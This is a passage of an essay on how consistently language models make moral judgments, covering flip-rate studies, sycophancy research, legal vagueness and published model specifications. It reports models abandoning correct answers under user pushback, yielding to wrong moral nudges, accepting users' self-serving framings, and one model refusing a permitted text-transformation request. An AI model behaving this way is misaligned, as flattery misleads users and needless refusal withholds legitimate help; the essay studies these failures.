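An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.78 for all 100 scenarios but 0.08 for the 21 disputed ones. Five models make ten pairs, and on average 5.4 pairs agreed about a disputed scenario, so the observed disagreement was 0.46. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, chance would produce a disagreement of 0.5, so alpha would be 1 − 0.46/0.5 = 0.08.

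This figure is close to what coin tossing would give, largely because of how Madur chose the scenarios. Madur split them into groups of 79 and 21 using the models' own answers, not an independent measure of difficulty. With every unanimous scenario set aside, the most agreement possible is four models against one, which gives six agreeing pairs out of ten. A split of three against two gives four. An average of 5.4 means that only one model dissented in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

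With reasoning on, alpha for the disputed scenarios rose to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. Madur had picked these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so we should expect agreement to rise somewhat even if reasoning has no effect. For the same reason, we should expect it to fall somewhat among the 79 scenarios on which all the models had agreed, and in four of those one model dissented with reasoning on.

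Madur's test worded each of ten scenarios in two ways without changing the meaning, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten. This looks much better than the results for Reddit posts. The models were newer, but they also had only two verdicts to choose from, and many scenarios were famous cases, such as the runaway trolley, that were almost certainly in their training data. A model may repeat the usual answer to a famous case without being as consistent about an everyday personal conflict.

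### Would a theory make models more consistent?

If models are inconsistent because commonsense rules are loose, an explicit moral theory might help. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) seems to offer evidence against this, reporting contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers within a single ethical theory. But the researchers tested only four scenarios, three theories and three small models that anyone can download. For each combination, they wrote three prompts and compared the answers in pairs.

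The 78% figure represents seven contradictions in nine comparisons, all about a scenario in which a woman with advanced dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her that he is at the shop. Across all four scenarios, there were 9 contradictions in 36 comparisons for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

The prompts also contained language that suggested a theory but no instruction to follow it, and they weren't always about the same act. In one deontological prompt, the question was whether it was morally correct to lie to the mother, which was described as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, the question was whether it was morally correct to tell her the truth, which was described as putting a rigid rule ahead of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Ross would have recognized both duties and had to weigh them. The label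 "deontological" doesn't settle which duty is stronger, so a model could follow deontology faithfully and still have trouble deciding.

Some of the contradictions are doubtful too. Nokhiz and colleagues translated each answer into formal logic and looked for conflicts. In one example, a model said in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. They treat these as inconsistent, but most people could accept both.

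The study therefore shows that hinting at a theory doesn't make small models consistent, but not whether instructing a model to apply a theory would make it more consistent than leaving it to use common sense. A fair test would give the same model the same cases with and without that instruction and compare the flip rates.

Madur's results suggest that the ethical frameworks that models name may have little to do with their verdicts. Each model had to say which framework it was using. Turning reasoning on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the named framework in 9% to 19%. Similarly, the members of the commission on medical research agreed more easily about what to do than about why.

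### Facts that ought to matter

A model that never changed its verdict would have a flip rate of zero but would be a bad adviser. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore tested whether models respond to changes that affect people's judgments. They took 302 dilemmas based on Gert's ten rules, each with one option that breaks a rule, and varied them by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with relatives or others close to the agent.

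Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that followed the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. These figures are averages over different question forms and option orders, so a preference for the option labelled A is unlikely to explain the shifts.

Whether the shifts were proper depends on what changed in the case. If the person who needs an illegal medicine is your own child, that is a new fact, and Gert's list of morally relevant questions includes one about a parent's responsibilities. Mentioning "terrified screams" is harder to assess. The screams may be evidence that the victims are suffering more than we had assumed, or they may only draw our attention to suffering we already knew about. Spelling out a benefit that was already obvious adds no fact, although it may correct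 an oversight.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted most, by 12 points, when the victims were close to the agent, and least, by 8 points, when the benefits were explicit. Most models, by contrast, were more sensitive to explicit benefits than to any other change. A model could agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently from them when circumstances changed. So matching people's verdicts on a fixed list of cases, as the makers of Delphi tried to do, doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what people think matters.

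### Holding firm for the wrong reasons

Users also argue with chatbots, and a good argument should sometimes change a verdict. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that gives in. They ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models, comparing results with and without one line of pushback. Flips were several times more common when a model had been close to undecided. On questions with a known answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

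Models seem to find it harder to tell correct nudges from incorrect ones on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), researchers nudged nine models towards correct and incorrect answers. On factual questions, the models yielded to correct nudges about 1.6 times as readily as to incorrect ones. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so whether the nudge was correct made almost no difference. The result was similar for questions on which at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, so ambiguous cases don't explain it. "Correct" here means matching a benchmark's label, which someone could dispute, but a model that could tell the two kinds of nudge apart should still have yielded less often to the incorrect ones.

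Training can make a model's moral verdicts steadier without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. It committed to verdicts more readily and changed them less when the order of the material changed. But it also accepted the user's description of a situation more often and became worse at identifying the morals of fables. This model would be more likely to agree with a user who described a selfish decision as self-care, yet it would score better on a test that only shuffled the options.

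## What changes when one AI system applies vague rules to millions of cases?

The four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed their verdict on an average of 7.5% of quarrels after a trivial edit. A friend who was just as inconsistent and gave moral advice once a month would give about one arbitrary answer a year. If people asked a single chatbot for a million such verdicts a day, 75,000 would depend on chance or on a detail like the weather. At 24.3%, the rate for a change of viewpoint, the figure would be 243,000.

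The figure of a million cases a day is only an illustration, and the rates come from older models judging disputes that people found hard enough to ask strangers about. But even a hundredth of the 7.5% rate would produce 750 arbitrary verdicts a day.

Cases that are rare for any one person also become routine. Suppose one moral question in 10,000 is about a promise to somebody who has since died. A person who faces five moral questions a year would meet one every 2,000 years, on average, while the chatbot would get 100 a day. A system this busy will always face some cases outside the "common circumstances" in which Sidgwick trusted the ordinary rules.

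These totals matter to the developer, who can predict that the hard cases will come and has to decide in advance how the system should handle them. They don't make any individual user worse off. Someone who asks about a dead brother's shop runs the same risk of a bad answer whether ten people use the chatbot or ten million.

A single system also replaces many different advisers. Suppose 60% of sensible people think the man must keep his brother's shop open, and 40% think he may close it. If a thousand people in his position each asked a different friend, about 400 would hear that they may close the shop. If they all asked one model that always gave the majority view, none would. The minority opinion would disappear from the advice even though nobody had refuted it. Asking another company's model might not help much, since Madur found that five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios. On the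 other hand, a developer who discovers a mistake can correct it for everybody at once, whereas doctors took well over a century to stop lying to their patients.

Users can also keep asking until they like the answer. A friend would notice someone retelling the same quarrel, but a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier attempts. If each rewording has a 10% chance of producing the verdict a user wants, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting it within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, and in a clear case no rewording may work. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model gave the same verdict under three different ways of asking only 35.7% of the time. They also worry about fairness, because a verdict may depend on how skilfully somebody tells the story.

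Finally, the verdicts may change the morality that the model learned from. What a promise covers depends partly, as Sidgwick noted, on what an average person would expect. If a popular chatbot keeps telling people that a promise lapses when keeping it becomes twice as hard, they may start to make and accept promises on that understanding. The chatbot's answer would then be correct partly because the chatbot had repeated it so often. Oaths of office changed in a similar way when enough people took them in a strained sense. This is a conjecture, and it applies mainly to rules that depend on shared expectations, not to rules such as the one against hurting people for fun.

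### Vehicles, chicken coops and speed limits

Courts have long had to apply vague words to case after case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases".

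The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even its core cases. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule probably wasn't meant to keep out monuments. Fuller was right that we need to know what a rule is for. But his example doesn't show that clear cases are rare, because most vehicles brought to a park are not meant as monuments.

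The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a case from 1951, when English law forbade people to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, pointing out that the law was partly meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about whether to give more weight to the purpose of the law or to the principle that people should not be punished for something the law has not clearly forbidden. *Law and Language* suggests that the law may have allowed either decision. Once the appeal court had decided, however, people could know that the law applied to a chicken coop on iron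 wheels.

Lawmakers can try to settle such questions beforehand. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court fills in afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so it makes sense to write a rule for situations that come up often.

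This seems to favour exact rules for a heavily used AI system. Suppose a committee spends 1,000 hours working out when a change of circumstances cancels a promise, and the result saves one minute per case. After 60,000 cases, it will have saved as much time as the committee spent. If one in a hundred of the chatbot's million daily questions concerned such a promise, it would reach 60,000 cases in six days.

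But the calculation assumes that applying a standard takes up somebody's time, and a model can apply a standard like "reasonable" in seconds. The remaining burden is on people who have to guess the model's answer. They are in the same position as the homeowner in Hooker's example, who couldn't predict whether the roofer would keep her promise.

Exact rules have drawbacks too. Endicott (1997) argued in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that lawmakers can't eliminate vagueness and that it leaves some legal questions without a settled answer. He has since argued that vague law can be better than precise law, because an exact line may be arbitrary, and because a vague standard can leave the decision to someone better placed to make it or encourage the people involved to settle things themselves. "Give reasonable notice" is a better rule for cancelling a dinner than "give 48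 hours' notice". A woman whose child falls ill 47 hours beforehand breaks the exact rule, while a man who can't be bothered to go obeys it by cancelling an hour earlier.

A word like "reasonable" also leaves people to think for themselves. According to *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, this may be a more respectful way to guide them, but it is hard to ensure that they and the officials who later judge them apply the word the same way. This is less of a problem when the person applying the standard is the only one affected by the result.

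### Written principles for AI

Some developers now publish the principles they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In the training method that Anthropic introduced with its first constitution, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use these judgments to train the final model. If a principle can be read in two ways, the training will reflect whichever reading the judging model used.

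In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how much room for interpretation Anthropic's 2023 constitution leaves. They turned it into 56 rules and asked five models whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. This isn't surprising, since it is hard to say whether advice about a spreadsheet, for example, indicates such a desire.

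The test is strict because a single dissenter breaks the consensus. If five judges each departed independently from the usual answer in 13% of cases, they would fail to be unanimous about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). So the result is compatible with fairly high agreement between any two judges. But a developer normally uses one judge, and would not know which of its readings the other four reject.

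Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between principles by having models write requests that set two values against each other, drawn from a list of 3,307. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%. They collected answers to over 300,000 such requests from twelve models and had a model score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six answers scored 1 and six scored 5, for example, the standard deviation would be 2. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

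Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. One of the judges was also among the five. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the cases where the OpenAI models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When such different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. But in most of the high-disagreement cases, at least one answer passed. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts, so the 9.7% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users run into them.

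The judges themselves agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one case, a user wanted help putting a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge approved of the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Another said the model should have complied because the Model Spec allows it to transform text that users supply. People might well disagree in the same way.

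Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence about a document. Models may disagree because their training differed, and a real contradiction will go unnoticed if every model resolves it in the same way. They therefore examined the text itself, dividing the Model Spec of August 2026 into 405 rules and having a model search for conflicting pairs. To report a pair, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, show that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

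The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule tells the model to translate without comment, and another tells it to point out false premises. When the researchers used the same groups of rules but didn't require a proof of each conflict, the model reported 221 inconsistencies, of which reviewers confirmed three. The document's exceptions and worked examples resolved most of the others.

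One of the five confirmed cases is doubtful. A mother describes putting her child at risk and then says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." The Model Spec says that the assistant *may* follow norms of politeness and that it should not flatter people. Because the first rule only gives permission, a model can satisfy both by being kind without telling her what she wants to hear. The translation case is a real clash. Xie and colleagues count two rules as inconsistent if they clash in any feasible situation. This test is stricter than Marcus's, and more useful for a system that will probably encounter that situation eventually.

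The two documents are very different, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that careful drafting can make outright contradictions rare, while vague boundaries are harder to remove. Zhang's judges often disagreed about whether a reply complied with the Model Spec, even when they had its full text.

### What developers can do about an unclear rule

The most direct remedy is for the developer to make the rule exact. He and colleagues automated this by having one model judge conversations under twelve different ways of reading a rule, borrowed from the ways judges interpret statutes. Some of these favour the narrow meaning of the words and others the purpose behind them. Another model then rewrote the rule until the twelve readings agreed more often. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

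*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of readings that give each verdict. With logarithms to base 2 and two possible verdicts, *H* is 0 when all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

However, the rewriting can change what a rule requires. One original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When this was changed to say that a reply must not "promote or condone" them, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the people who checked this revision did not think it substantially changed the meaning. But a bread recipe meets only the new rule, because it neither promotes torture nor opposes it. The new rule is easier to apply partly because a reply no longer has to speak against these things, only to avoid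 supporting them. Sidgwick had found that people who agree on a loose rule may disagree about the exact one, whereas here the rewriting produced agreement by changing the rule.

Developers could also have the system follow a record of past decisions. Courts follow precedents, which can rule out some readings that a rule's words alone would allow. He and his colleagues point out that AI training has no equivalent of precedent, or of the appeals that let a higher court correct a lower one. Precedents would let a system decide cases about chicken coops as they come up, without defining "vehicle" for every purpose. They would also make it harder for a user to get a new verdict by retelling the same story.

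Relying on past cases has the same weakness as casuistry, because someone still has to decide which past case the new one resembles. If the system has ruled that a man may close his dead brother's shop because it earns nothing, it is unclear whether a woman may sell her dead father's farm, which still earns a little. The first decision would also have more influence than it deserves just because it came first. A busy system could repeat a bad precedent thousands of times before anyone reviewed it. The record of past cases would also contain many people's private disputes.

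A third option is for the system to ask the user a question or explain that people disagree. Asking works well when a missing fact would settle the matter, such as whether Sam's pipes are dripping or flooding the kitchen. If the chatbot asked one 30-second question in each of the 75,000 unstable cases, its users would spend a total of 625 hours a day answering, but each would spend only half a minute. However, the user is often a party to the dispute, and the other party isn't there to answer.

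Explaining the disagreement is honest when sensible people disagree. Users can then choose whichever side suits them, but they at least know they are choosing, unlike users who get a favourable verdict because of how they happened to word the question. A model may also tell users too often that people disagree. Someone who has promised to return a book on Friday and doesn't feel like it should not be told that opinions differ. Explaining is also not enough when the system has to act, for instance by sending a payment or cancelling an appointment.

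### Acting only when every sharpening agrees

A more cautious remedy is to act only if every acceptable way of making the rule exact gives the same verdict. Some legal systems similarly apply vague criminal laws only in clear cases. Under that principle, Burr would probably have been acquitted, since it was at least arguable that his chicken coop was not a vehicle.

Suppose Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour Omar to a clinic every Tuesday until July. The round trip takes 20 minutes. In May the journey changes, and she asks the AI assistant that manages her diary to cancel next Tuesday's drive if her promise no longer binds her. Omar is not answering his phone.

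The assistant first checks the parts of the rule that everyone accepts. Nadia and Omar understood the promise the same way, Omar didn't trick Nadia into making it, and he hasn't released her from it. So the answer depends on whether circumstances have "materially changed".

Next it needs a list of acceptable sharpenings. Each must give the right answer in clear cases. For example, "a promise lapses whenever keeping it is inconvenient" is not acceptable, because it would excuse someone who didn't feel like returning a book. Suppose three sharpenings pass:

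- the promise lapses if keeping it takes more than twice as long as expected;
- it lapses if keeping it takes more than five times as long as expected;
- it lapses only if keeping it no longer serves the purpose it was made for.

The assistant then applies all three. The table shows the results for three possible changes.

| What has changed | More than twice as long | More than five times as long | Purpose gone | Result |
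|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks make the trip 30 minutes | Binds | Binds | Binds | Binds |
| The clinic moves, and the trip takes 60 minutes | Lapsed | Binds | Binds | Split |
| The clinic moves, the trip takes 4 hours, and Omar can get the same treatment across the street | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed |

The assistant should leave the drive in the diary in the roadworks case. In the four-hour case, it may cancel the drive, though it should let Omar know. It did not have to decide how much longer is too long in either case.

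When the clinic moves and the trip takes an hour, the promise binds on some sharpenings but not on others, so the test doesn't settle whether it binds. But the assistant affects what happens even if it does nothing, because the drive then stays in the diary and Nadia loses 40 extra minutes. If it cancels, Omar may miss his treatment. It therefore needs another rule for such cases, and somebody has to justify that rule too.

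The best approach is to look for an action that all the sharpenings allow. None of them forbids Nadia to drive Omar, and the drive can be cancelled later, whereas a missed appointment may be hard to replace. So the assistant can keep the drive in Nadia's diary, tell her that people disagree about whether an hour is too much, and ask Omar by message whether he could find another lift. The problem is solved if Omar releases her, but if he insists, Nadia has to decide for herself.

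This default is sensible in a single case, but it always favours the person who received the promise. If a million people's assistants adopted it, nearly every unclear case would be decided against the person who made the promise. The default also doesn't settle what Nadia should do if her mother needs her at the same time. That would be weight indeterminacy, which can't be removed by making the rule about promises more precise.

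The test also depends on who makes the list. Some people think only Omar can release Nadia, however long the journey becomes. Adding their view as a fourth sharpening would make the four-hour case a split as well. Adding a sharpening can turn agreement into a split but never the reverse, so a developer can make the system more or less willing to act by choosing which opinions count as acceptable. The developer could use a panel of models to make the list, but models trained on similar text may all leave out a view that many people hold.

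### Should everyone get the same answer?

One might object that all these remedies, apart from explaining the disagreement, aim at a uniformity that nobody needs. If sensible people disagree about whether Nadia is bound, there is no harm in some drivers in her position going and others staying home. Gert thought that some moral disagreements were permanent. A society where people try different answers may also find out which works best. On this view, a system that gives everybody the same answer treats one reasonable opinion as the only one.

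The usual reply is that we should treat like cases alike. If Nadia and another driver have made the same promise and face the same hour-long drive, it seems unfair for an assistant to excuse one and not the other. But this principle is hard to apply to vague rules. A tyre doesn't become bald by losing one molecule of rubber, and a promise doesn't lapse because the drive takes one minute longer. Yet if a 20-minute drive doesn't release Nadia from her promise, and one more minute never makes a difference, then a four-hour drive doesn't release her either. An exact limit avoids this result, but it treats two almost identical drives differently. As *Marry Me a Little* argues about law, we want precise rules, equal treatment of like cases and room for justified exceptions, but we can't fully have all three.

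How much uniformity matters depends on who is deciding and for whom. When Nadia asks for advice about her own promise, she can hear both views and choose, and another driver can choose differently. Each can explain the choice to the neighbour who was relying on them. But when an airline uses a model to decide which passengers deserve a refund after a storm, the passengers haven't chosen the model's output and can't replace it with their own judgment, so two people with the same ticket and the same delay should get the same decision. An exact published rule is probably better here, even if it is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases, provided passengers can appeal to a person.

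Respect for disagreement also doesn't justify every kind of variation. When two friends give Nadia different advice, each has a view and can defend it. But if a model excuses her from her promise when she calls the drive "a trek", and holds her to it when she calls it "an hour in the car", the difference comes from her wording rather than from a moral disagreement. Omar could reasonably complain about that, even if he accepted that sensible people disagree about the promise.
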